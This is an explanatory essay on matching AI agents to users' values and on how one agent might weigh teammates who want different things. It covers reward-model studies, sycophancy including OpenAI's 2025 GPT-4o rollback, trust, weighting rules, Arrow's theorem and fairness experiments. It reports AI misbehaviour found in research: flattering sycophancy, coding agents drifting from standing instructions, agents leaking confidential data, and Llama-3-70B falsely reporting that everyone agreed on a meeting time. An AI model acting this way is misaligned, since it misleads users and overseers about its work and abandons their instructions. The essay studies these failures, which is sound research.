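Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores candidate replies so that training can favour the better ones. If the reward model misreads a user's profile, training will pass the mistake on to the agent. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models, given a user profile and two replies, picked the reply that suited the user. Some were purpose-built reward models, and others were general language models acting as judges. Each full profile contained about 200 value statements, based on a real respondent's survey answers, and four style preferences, such as for brevity or warmth.

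Even the best model chose correctly no more than 75% of the time when given the full profile, but accuracy exceeded 99% with only the relevant statements. The higher figure is partly a result of how the conversations were selected, because the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with the relevant statements. It still shows that the replies were distinguishable, so the errors with the full profile came largely from failing to find or use the right statements. Targeted prompting avoids this problem by selecting the values first.

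Without a profile, the models favoured secular replies, which expressed low regard for the importance of God, low national pride and a wish for less respect for authority. They had a more moderate preference for replies that put quality of life ahead of economic and physical security. Most also preferred long, formal replies. When one reply matched the user's values, the other matched the user's preferred style, and the instructions didn't rank the two, the models chose the style match 33 percentage points more often. An agent trained on these models' scores could learn to address a religious user warmly while still giving secular advice.

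### Stated values and chosen actions

A model can describe a profile correctly and then act against it. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values six language models stated with the actions they chose, and found that the two matched poorly. The size of the mismatch varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) looked for the same gap in written advice. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, a model stated whether advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. It then wrote the advice, and another model labelled the values in it. On an agreement score where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o reached about 0.45, compared with 0.30 for random labels. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step beforehand lowered its score to 0.42. Two of the three other models also scored lower with this reasoning,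 while Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher.

GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of the advice. The scoring may exaggerate the overall gap between reasoning and advice, because a value missing from the advice counts as neutral, and a short reply can hardly promote every value that a model endorses. Still, a designer who reads only the reasoning could wrongly believe that the model had applied an ambitious user's profile. Rakshit and colleagues got better results from checking and rewriting the final reply than from correcting the reasoning.

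The gap also appears when models use tools. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in simulated software environments, where an agent's actions reveal its priorities. Four models showed different priorities in these tasks than in multiple-choice versions of the same items. Across 14 models, benevolence tended to rank near the bottom of Schwartz's values, which casts doubt on the idea that models are prosocial by default.

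Priorities also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its instructions. When the researchers moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a simple harness to OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second among the model's priorities. A profile tested in one harness may therefore need retesting in another.

Dong and colleagues then tried to give three agents a new ranking of five moral values. A prompt put an average of 1.3 values in exactly the right place, compared with one for a random order. Instructions packaged as a "skill" for the agent to use put 3.7 in the right place. The comparison favours skills, because the researchers counted only each agent's best harness for skills but tested prompts in the simple harness. Counting only exact places is also harsh. For GPT-5.4, the prompt moved care from fifth to second, one place short of its target, and this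 counted as a miss.

### Whether a profile lasts through a long task

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested one reply to each dilemma, but an agent may make hundreds of decisions with the same profile, and other things it reads along the way can compete with that profile. Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, sent four web agents to shop and book travel on copies of real websites. Telling an agent what its user valued changed its choices. For example, one agent searched for family-owned cafés for a user who valued tradition. But agents often stopped searching early when pages had discount and bestseller badges. GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps with the badges and 5.9 without them. Some agents cited universalism and then simply clicked on a discount, so their explanations didn't show that they had departed from the profile.

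*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models gradually lose an assigned character in long conversations and return to their default behaviour. This happens faster when the conversation has a goal. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this drift in programming work in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Coding agents handled 12 requests in a row under a standing instruction, such as one to favour speed over repeated security checks, while comments in the code contained arguments against it. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed instruction in every run. It drifted little when the instruction favoured security and the comments contained arguments for speed.

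A crew that puts speed first could have the same trouble with a rescue agent that reads one hazard warning after another. But the comments in the code were designed to persuade, and some users would want an agent to take a security warning seriously. Models also drift in different directions. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned an instruction to protect privacy.

Drift was rare in the simulated societies of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), where 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, moved away from their early values by the stricter measure. These characters held conversations and did not face the pressures of the coding tasks. The measure compares a character's later values with those it expressed in its first two conversations, so a character that ignored its assigned values from the beginning would count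 as stable.

Steering vectors and adapters might last longer than written instructions, because they act on every word the model produces instead of falling further back in the conversation as it grows. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested only single replies, so their results can't show whether this happens. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that models with excellent scores on single answers could still drift over long contexts, and it recommends simulating long tasks before deployment. For the rescue agent, that would mean measuring how much delay it accepts per point of risk at both the start and end of a shift.

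## Does an agent with matching values lead to better decisions?

The main objection to value matching is that similarity can raise trust without making an agent more reliable. Suppose a rescue agent shares the crew leader's priorities but badly underestimates the chance that a floor will collapse. Its reasoning sounds familiar to the leader, who follows its advice and sends the crew in. The leader might have questioned the same estimate from an agent with different priorities.

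Testing the objection requires some standard for a good decision. Researchers can count errors when a question has a correct answer, but there usually isn't one when people are weighing one value against another. An experiment can then measure how much advice changes people's decisions, but not whether the decisions get better. The reconnaissance studies did score performance, but matching did not significantly improve it.

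### How often an agent disagrees, and how often it persuades

In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) report a randomised experiment on ethical dilemmas such as who should receive a donated kidney. Participants received either no AI recommendations, recommendations from a system with ethical values similar to their own, or recommendations from a system with different values. The dissimilar system had the larger overall effect on decisions, but when a participant and the system disagreed, the similar system was more likely to change the participant's mind.

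Both results can be true, because advice can only change a decision that it contradicts:

share of decisions changed = share of cases with disagreement × share of disagreements in which the person switches

In a hypothetical example, if a dissimilar system disagrees with people in 50% of cases and persuades them in 20% of those, it changes 10% of all decisions. If a similar system disagrees in only 15% of cases but persuades people in 30% of those, it changes 4.5% of all decisions.

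A designer who wants a crew to heed a rare warning should care most about the 30%, and the 10% should concern anyone who worries that a widely used system could shift thousands of decisions towards its own values. Narayanan and colleagues also made a preliminary analysis of such shifts across a population.

Narayanan and colleagues found that participants switched more often because of the values the system displayed through its recommendations, not because they perceived it as similar. The similar system may have seemed persuasive partly because it contradicted people mainly when they were undecided. A system that weighs patients almost as a person does will disagree with that person mainly when two patients are nearly tied, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people often answer such pairs differently from one day to the next.

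### Advice from machines that make the same mistakes

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) tested whether similarity helps people answer correctly, using questions that have a right answer. Participants judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicted whether a defendant would commit a new crime within two years, or predicted whether someone on a speed date wanted to see the other person again.

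The researchers had 305 people answer questions without help to find out which ones people tend to get wrong. They then built decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. One kind erred only on the questions people found hardest, another only on the easiest, and a third at random. Another 596 people answered 50 questions each, saw an aid's advice on each one and then gave a final answer. For the first 25 questions, they learned after each answer whether they and the aid had been right. For the other 25, they gained or lost ten cents per answer.

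The table compares aids that made mistakes where people do with aids that made mistakes where people rarely do. The last two rows are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| | Human-like errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the person and the aid first disagreed | 26% | 57% |
| Disagreements in which the person switched | 43% | 26% |
| All decisions that switched to the aid's answer | 11% | 15% |
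| Correct opposing advice accepted | 47% | 36% |
| Incorrect opposing advice accepted | 34% | 12% |

The first three rows follow the same pattern as the invented kidney numbers. The last row supports the objection, because people accepted wrong advice nearly three times as often from the aids with human-like errors. They also rated these aids as more useful and predictable than those with the opposite errors, and thought they were about 6 percentage points more accurate, although the two kinds were equally accurate.

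An agent that shares its user's blind spots can't correct them. On questions that most people got wrong, the aid with human-like errors often gave the same wrong answer, and people did better with the aid that had the opposite errors. On easy questions, people did better with the human-like aid, and the other aid led some people to abandon correct answers.

Suppose a crew leader and an agent are each right about 70% of buildings. If they misjudge the same buildings, the agent's advice cannot raise the leader's accuracy above 70%. If they never misjudge the same building, at least one of them is right about each building. A leader who always chose the right judgment when they disagreed would then reach 100%, while one who always chose the wrong judgment would fall to 40%.

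Real participants were somewhere in between. In an exploratory analysis, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that the aids with the opposite errors improved final accuracy slightly more, though the difference was of borderline significance. These aids also fell further short of their potential, because people rejected so much of their good advice.

People's confidence in their own answers may explain part of the difference in acceptance. When an aid with human-like errors contradicts someone, that person has usually given an uncommon answer and may already doubt it. An aid with the opposite errors more often contradicts common answers.

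The experiment varied mistakes, not values. The researchers created the mistakes by altering correct answers, so real systems would probably differ less sharply. But an agent that learns values from a user's choices can also learn the user's mistakes, such as a habit of exaggerating small risks.

### When matching turns into flattery

Language models often agree with users, flatter them and avoid challenging their views, even when criticism would be more useful. Researchers call this sycophancy. Value matching becomes sycophancy if a designer treats agreement as the goal. Suppose a crew leader who has always put safety first wants to go straight into a building because onlookers are shouting. An agent matched to the leader's lasting priorities would advise waiting for the drone, whereas a sycophantic agent would endorse going in.

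In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

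OpenAI trains its models to produce replies that score well on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy yet and released the update because of the users' positive response.

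OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also promised users more control over the model's personality, because a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. Personalisation could make sycophancy worse, though, if the model adapts to whatever pleases each user in the moment. This risk is smaller when users choose settings in advance, because they don't yet know which of their opinions the model will contradict.

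Experiments have since found the same gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict with someone became less willing to repair it. Yet they trusted the model more, rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again than people who received other advice. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

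Part of the appeal is feeling understood. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A flattering agent could therefore score well on a questionnaire about whether it understands its user. Hegemann and colleagues feared something similar if developers trained agents on their scale.

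An agent that resists its users can get lower ratings from them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. On a factual test in which a user repeatedly argued for another answer, a version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time. The ordinary version was right 59.6% of the time, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

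Two more studies used the same versions. In one, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 different people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not significantly improve its ratings. Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails. However, people who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary one.

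Accuracy could make little difference in these tasks. A debate about the working week has no correct answer, and a polite email to a property manager rarely depends on a disputed fact. The studies by Naveed and Fain show that people may rate a more accurate agent lower, but not how much its accuracy would help someone making a medical or financial decision.

Agreeable advice can still contain useful information. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, both moral and non-moral. The model flattered participants and gave them more of the considerations that supported their initial leanings. Its advice still moved them away from those leanings on average, which most of the experts surveyed had not predicted. A more sycophantic model had a smaller effect. Moving away from a first inclination isn't always an improvement,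 but the result suggests that ordinary levels of flattery don't usually harden people's views.

Participants in that experiment did not prefer greater sycophancy. This fits the ratings that Naveed and Fain collected, but in the experiment with 500 people, most chose the sycophantic system. The results may differ because those 500 people were choosing a partner for more conversation, whereas the people Schwardmann studied had a decision to make and so had more reason to want information.

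### Competence, alignment and the user's interests

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that trust is justified when the available evidence gives the user good reason to believe that the assistant deserves it. An assistant deserves trust only if it is competent, meaning that it can do what it is supposed to do, and aligned with the user's values and interests. On this account, neither approval nor similarity is a sufficient reason to trust an agent.

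The rescue agent that shares the leader's priorities but misjudges floors is aligned with the leader's values but not competent. Manzini and colleagues describe the reverse, an assistant that seems like a friend who is good at booking holidays but favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access to the user. Their example also shows why they apply both conditions to developers, since a company can have the skill to build an aligned assistant but a commercial reason not to.

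Some philosophers reject the question because they think people can rely on machines but not trust them. They argue that trust involves beliefs about someone's motives and commitments, and that machines have neither. Manzini and colleagues agree that AI systems lack such states, but reply that trust also involves uncertainty, and that users can't be sure what a complex system with some autonomy will do. People also feel that they trust such systems, and can be harmed when that trust is misplaced.

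The alignment condition covers the user's interests as well as their values, which is its most important detail for value matching because a value profile describes only the values. Someone in a quarrel may rank loyalty and kindness highly, and would probably be better off repairing the relationship, yet enjoy being told that they did nothing wrong. Telling them so would serve neither their values nor their interests. As stated, the condition also concerns only the user, so an agent might meet it and still treat the other person in the quarrel unfairly.

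Users can seldom check for themselves whether an assistant is competent or aligned with them. They may lack the expertise to judge its advice, and they know much less than the developer about what it was built to do. A friendly manner can also make an assistant seem aligned when it isn't. Manzini and colleagues therefore call for evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight.

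### Telling users what an agent values

Labelling an agent with its values is a simple way to give users some of this evidence. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested a label on 76 people in the US and 73 in India. The researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion and security, and turned its typical answers into bar charts. Participants wrote two short texts, such as a description of a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue their sentences.

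One group saw no charts, and another saw the charts just before writing, without having answered the 15 questions. The remaining participants answered the questions first, then saw either the model's answers alone or the model's answers beside their own. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the final text that the AI wrote.

Reliance was 20% lower on average among people who saw the charts. The drop was significant only for those who had not answered the questions first. Their reliance averaged 0.238, compared with 0.364 for people who saw no charts. Showing people their own values beside the model's did not reduce reliance further. Even the significant result is less certain than it looks, because the test has 156 degrees of freedom for 79 people, which suggests that the analysis treated each person's two texts as independent evidence.

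People whose values differed more from the model's tended to rely on it less, as one would expect if they were judging how well its values matched theirs. But Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions participants saw were neutral on the values in the charts. The label may therefore have worked as a general warning that AI is not neutral, without helping people identify the suggestions that reflected unwelcome values.

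Texts by people who saw the charts without first answering the questions were also less alike than texts by people who saw no charts (an average similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.53, where identical texts would score 1). But texts in the other two groups with charts were more alike (0.58 and 0.60), so labelling does not seem to make people's writing more individual in general.

The study measured how much people relied on the AI. It couldn't test whether they would reject bad advice and keep good advice, because no suggestion about a favourite food is wrong. A crew that saw a similar chart for its rescue agent might discount the agent's accurate hazard warnings along with the priorities the crew dislikes. This possibility is worth considering before requiring developers to disclose an agent's profile.

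### When good advice goes unheeded

Defenders of matching can reply that reliable advice is useless if nobody follows it. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people accepted 36% of the correct opposing advice from aids that made unfamiliar errors, compared with 47% from aids that made human-like errors. In the experiment with 2,144 Americans, perceived political bias similarly made a chatbot less able to correct misconceptions. Manzini and colleagues count misplaced distrust as a harm because people who refuse an assistant that would have served them well lose its help with education, work or long-term decisions.

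The strength of this reply depends on how much less an agent notices when it resembles its user. Suppose a crew overlooks 20 hazards in a year. An agent with the crew's blind spots notices 4 of them, and one with different blind spots notices 12. If the crew accepts correct warnings at the rates from the experiment, it will act on about two warnings from the similar agent (47% of 4) and about four from the dissimilar one (36% of 12). At these rates, the crew will act on more warnings from the similar agent only if that agent notices more than about three-quarters as many hazards as the other. This calculation ignores false alarms, which take up time, though people accepted incorrect advice much less often from the aids with unfamiliar errors.

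An agent might be able to share a leader's priorities without copying the leader's mistakes. A rescue agent, for example, could weigh risk against delay as the leader does but estimate hazards from its own sensors and records. Narayanan and colleagues varied an adviser's values, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues varied an adviser's errors, but neither experiment combined shared values with independent errors. Shared priorities might also make a crew more willing to accept the agent's hazard estimates, including wrong ones, so the crew would need a record of how often those estimates had been right.

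## How should one agent weigh teammates who want different things?

Most experiments on value matching pair an agent with one person, so it is clear whose values the agent should share. This is less clear in a crew, where teammates may want different things. If the leader would accept five minutes of delay to lower risk by one point and the medic would accept only one minute, an agent that copies the leader is a poor match for the medic, and an agent set to their average matches neither. The agent has a separate similarity to each teammate, and raising one will often lower another.

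Language models are poorly prepared to weigh teammates' competing requests. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that developers mostly train models on conversations with a single user and reward each reply with a single score. The interfaces the researchers tested had no separate roles for different users, so they had to combine everyone's messages into one user message with names attached. The model then has to work out from the text who wants what and whose request takes priority.

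### A weighted sum with limits

Yang and colleagues treat each teammate as a principal, a person whose instructions and interests the agent should serve. The agent looks for the permitted action *a* with the highest total:

w₁ × U₁(a) + w₂ × U₂(a) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(a)

Each U is a person's utility, which measures how well the action serves that person, including whether it completes their task, protects their private information and fits their preferences. Each w is the weight given to that person's utility.

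Two kinds of rule determine which actions the agent may consider. A precedence rule excludes any action that satisfies one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. An access rule excludes any action that reveals private information to someone without permission to see it. The agent weighs benefits only among the actions that remain, so no benefit to the rest of the crew can outweigh these rules. An agent that knows about the medic's heart condition could not tell the technician, even if that would improve the plan.

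The formula doesn't set the weights, so someone has to supply them. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) derives them from each person's authority level, either in proportion to the level or more steeply. With levels of 9 and 3, proportional weights give the senior person 75% of the total weight, while squaring the levels first gives 90%. Even with an organisation chart that shows who is senior, the designer has to decide how much more that person's preferences should count. Yang and colleagues warn that using seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities. They recommend basing authority on explicit policies about ownership, delegation and consent, and letting users contest the agent's decisions.

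### One crew, three answers

Suppose the rescue crew can go in at once (A), send two people in while the drone scans ahead of them (B), or wait for the drone to finish (C). The medic, a technician and the leader each score the plans from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Medic | Technician | Leader | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: go in at once | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| B: go in behind the drone | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
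| C: wait for the drone | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

If the agent weights everyone equally, it chooses A, which has the highest total score. If it protects whoever would be worst off, it chooses B, because nobody scores B below 4. If the leader has authority over the others, it chooses C.

Giving the leader more weight never makes the agent choose B, the compromise that all three could tolerate. If the leader's weight is w and the others each have a weight of 1, the totals are 19 for A, 11 + 4w for B and 1 + 10w for C. A stays ahead until w reaches 1.8, when A and C tie at 19 and B has 18.2. Above 1.8, the agent switches from A, which the leader scores at 0, to C, which the medic scores at 0.

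Adjusting the other weights doesn't help. B beats A only if the leader's weight is greater than the medic's and technician's combined, and it beats C only if the leader's weight is less than the medic's plus two-thirds of the technician's. Both can't be true at once, because the crew could do at least as well by alternating between A and C. If it used A on 60% of missions and C on 40%, the average scores would be 6, 5.8 and 4, compared with 6, 5 and 4 for B. Taking turns might be reasonable over many low-stakes decisions, but on each dangerous mission it would leave someone with a plan they score at 0.

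To get the compromise on a single mission, the designer has to build it into the rule. Yang and colleagues' formulation allows this. If the designer also excluded any plan that a teammate scores below 3, only B would remain.

### Whether one person's 10 equals another's

Adding up scores assumes that a point means the same thing from everyone. Suppose the leader had used a scale from 0 to 20 and scored the plans 0, 8 and 20. The leader's priorities would be the same, but C would now have the highest total, with 21 points against 19 for each of the others. Scaling up a person's scores has the same effect as giving them more weight, so a teammate who realises this can gain influence by exaggerating.

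Another weakness of the worst-off rule is that one person's generous scoring can change the agent's choice. If the leader added 6 points to every plan, the totals would keep the same order, but the lowest score would be 6 for A and 5 for B, so the agent would choose A. Centring each person's scores on their own average, as in the Schwartz questionnaire, corrects for generous scoring but not for stretching scores over a wider range.

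A designer can correct for both by rescaling everyone's answers so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. But this assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. If plan A might kill the technician but only annoy the leader, rescaling would hide how much more the technician has at stake.

Economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can compare how satisfied different people are. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. John Harsanyi later replied that people routinely make these comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's position. A designer can avoid part of the problem by asking all teammates to state their priorities in the same physical unit, such as minutes of delay per point of risk. The designer can then compare their priorities, but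 still can't compare how much each teammate would mind if the agent overruled them.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An agent could ignore the scores and use only each person's ranking of the plans. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this approach has a limit. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

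- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting can fail to produce a clear order. If three people rank the plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The rescue crew avoids this cycle because the medic and technician both rank the plans A-B-C, so that order wins the majority vote. But the rankings don't show how strongly the leader objects to A.

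The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it does not show that fair group decisions are impossible. It doesn't apply to rules that use comparable scores, such as adding up the teammates' scores or favoring the worst-off teammate. That is one reason comparability matters so much. A strict hierarchy, in which the leader's ranking always wins, meets the first two conditions but violates the third.

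The theorem also requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but real disagreements often have more structure. If the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal, majority votes cannot form a cycle, and the middle person's ideal wins. Suppose the technician accepts two minutes of delay per point of risk, so the crew's rates are five, two and one. The average is 2.67, just above the 2.5 at which the rescue agent's advice changes, so an agent using the average would send the drone, while one using the median of two would send the crew in. The median is also harder to manipulate. The medic could lower the average to 2.33 and reverse the decision by claiming a rate of zero, but the median would stay at two.

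### Whether language models can follow the rules

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark in which simulated colleagues share one agent. Scores in the table are out of 100, and the medians come from the models' published results.

| Test | What the model has to do | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Choose which requests to accept | 15 | 79 | 97 |
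| Conflicting instructions | Carry out the instructions | 30 | 80 | 93 |
| Access control | Keep information from unauthorised people | 77 | 92 | 100 |
| Access control | Give it to authorised people | 55 | 77 | 98 |
| Meeting scheduling | Find a time that suits everyone required | 23 | 51 | 80 |

In the instruction test, a chief executive might order a halt to development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue. The prompt told the agent to follow the person with more authority whenever requests conflicted. Conflict still made nearly every model less accurate at carrying out instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% with compatible requests to 62% with conflicting ones, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, fell only from 94% to 91%.

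Some models also seem to infer authority from job titles. In a variant of this test, the person with the most junior title had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models tested did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 70.3% to 63.6%.

In the access test, the agent guarded something confidential, such as a salary database, while unauthorised users pressed for it, invented permissions or played a role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the 26 models at serving authorised people (97.5) and the worst at keeping others out (77.3). GPT-5.2 leaked nothing, but gave authorised people what they were entitled to only 61% of the time. GLM-5.3 did well on both (98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for service), so a model can protect confidential information and still be helpful. For many models, privacy weakened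 as the conversation went on, with Claude Sonnet 5 falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

Scheduling was the hardest test. In one conversation, Llama-3-70B wrote that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although a required participant had just said this time was impossible. Yang and colleagues then repeated the test with the same calendars but a single organiser who answered for everyone. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for each of the four models they tried, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in keeping track of separate people. The absolute success rates are less certain because they also depended on which model played the participants, and a weaker one lowered them by 3 to 28 points.

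In all three tests, the researchers had already decided how to resolve disagreements. The first went by authority, the second went by a list of names, and the third gave everyone equal weight as long as the required people could attend. The scores therefore measure compliance with a rule, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, not the ability to find a fair compromise. If the rescue crew's disagreement appeared in the instruction test, C would be marked correct and B wrong.

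When the rules are known in advance, software outside the model can enforce them. The system that Fan and colleagues built first looks up each user's permissions, then writes each person's reply in a separate context that excludes the other users' conversations. It scans the reply and replaces it with a refusal if it contains protected terms that the user may not see. In tests with four models on Muses-Bench, the system met its privacy goal under every kind of attack and served authorised users better than the standard set-up. It can't help a team that hasn't agreed on a rule, though. And because the scan depends on a list of protected terms, it suits passwords and salary figures better than a confidence that someone could reveal in many different words.

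### Value dams and flows

Value sensitive design deals with disagreements while people can still change the design. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes tensions between values within one person, between people and between groups. It recommends looking for solutions in organisational policy as well as in the technology. A rescue crew might settle some conflicts by agreeing before each mission who may call off an entry.

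In value dams and flows, one of the methods in the survey, designers first remove any design option that even a small share of the people affected strongly object to (the dams). They then favour the remaining options that many people find appealing (the flows). Miller and colleagues used the method in 2007 at a large software organisation that was building a shared store of code and knowledge. It helped them choose features and policies that balanced employees' privacy and anonymity with their reputations. Another team showed patients with implanted heart devices mock-ups of security measures, including a password tattooed in ultraviolet ink, and used the method to rule out those the patients found objectionable.

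Researchers have usually treated objections from about 7% to 10% of people as enough to remove an option, though Friedman and colleagues call the right threshold an open question. In an organisation of 200, that means 14 to 20 people. In a crew of three, one person is 33%, so any member can veto an option. If a score of 0 or 1 counts as a strong objection, the leader blocks A, the medic and technician block C, and only B remains.

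The method doesn't add up people's scores, so it doesn't matter whether the medic's 10 equals the leader's. It relies on people reporting strong objections honestly, because anyone who learns how it works can block an option by overstating a mild dislike. It can also rule out every option, which may be acceptable when designers are picking features and can invent new ones, but a crew outside a damaged building has to do something.

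The person trapped in the building never uses the agent. Value sensitive design would still count that person, but Yang and colleagues' weighted sum has terms only for users. Unless the designer adds a term or rule to protect the trapped person, the agent could satisfy the whole crew with a plan that leaves that person waiting too long.

### How teammates judge a robot that divides resources

People on a team also notice how an agent treats them compared with their colleagues. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a version of Tetris in which two players shared a board and tried to get the highest joint score. An algorithm, presented as a robot, decided who would control the next seven pieces. It estimated each player's skill from their past scores, added a bonus for players who had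 had fewer turns, and favoured the player with the higher total. It also had to give each player at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns, depending on the group.

The analysis covered 282 people. The weaker player in each pair trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum. Trust was also higher with equal turns than with the 25% minimum, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061). The evidence for an overall effect is modest, because the published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.045, not the 0.025 printed beside it.

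Guaranteeing weaker players more turns did not significantly lower the teams' scores, and the median score was higher. Weaker players scored less per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they put in less effort. In the 25% group, weaker players also rated their own share as less fair than the stronger players rated theirs (3.97 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale). One participant thought favouring the more competent player made sense "but was why it felt unfair".

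Unequal treatment can also affect how teammates get along. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Claure, 2024) summarises experiments in which unfair allocation caused tension within teams, and people who received more from a machine felt empowered over their teammates. In another game, a robot helped one of two competing players more than the other, and perceptions of fairness depended on when the unfair help occurred. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends asking people about fairness several times during an interaction, rather than once at the end, as earlier studies usually did.

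It is also hard to tell what people are judging when they call an allocation fair. Chang, Trafton and colleagues (2021), in *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, showed 95 people animations of a robot and two humans preparing a restaurant, with everyone doing the same amount of work. The animations varied in whether both humans could do equally many of the tasks they were best at, and whether the robot spent equal time working on the same tasks as each of them. Viewers' ratings generally followed these measures, but their ratings of how fairly the robot divided its time also reflected who got to use their strengths. A crew member who complains about an agent's priorities might similarly be reacting to how it divides the work.

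Those viewers were watching other people's work. In the later *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) had participants decorate virtual cookies while a simulated robot assigned the tasks. They extended the measure to cover preferences as well as skills, and found that it might not match how fair the work felt to people as team members. The formula adds the difference between two teammates' skill at their assigned tasks to the difference in how much they like those tasks, and counts a sum of zero as perfectly fair. An allocation can therefore get a perfect score when one person has all the tasks they are good at and the other has all the tasks they enjoy, or when both are equally bad at their tasks and equally dislike them.

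The researchers then designed an algorithm that balanced efficiency with a measure based on equity, and participants tended to find it fairer than one that optimized only for efficiency. But the first test had only six participants and the second had seven, so the results are mainly useful for suggesting ideas to test in larger studies.

These experiments all divide something a team can share, such as turns, tasks or a robot's time, but a decision about whether to send the drone affects everyone at once. An agent could still borrow the minimum share from the Tetris study and guarantee that each teammate's preferred plan is chosen in, say, a quarter of the disagreements. That might work for meeting times or the order of routine jobs. In a rescue, the agent would sometimes recommend a plan the leader considers reckless, because it was another teammate's turn, and the leader would have to accept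 that.

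## Should each person have their own agent, or should the team share one?

If the rescue crew's leader and medic each had an agent matched to their own priorities, neither would have to accept the other's profile or an average of the two. But the crew has only one drone, so two agents that would use it differently would still have to agree on one plan. The crew's disagreement would then be settled between the agents instead of in the settings of a shared one.

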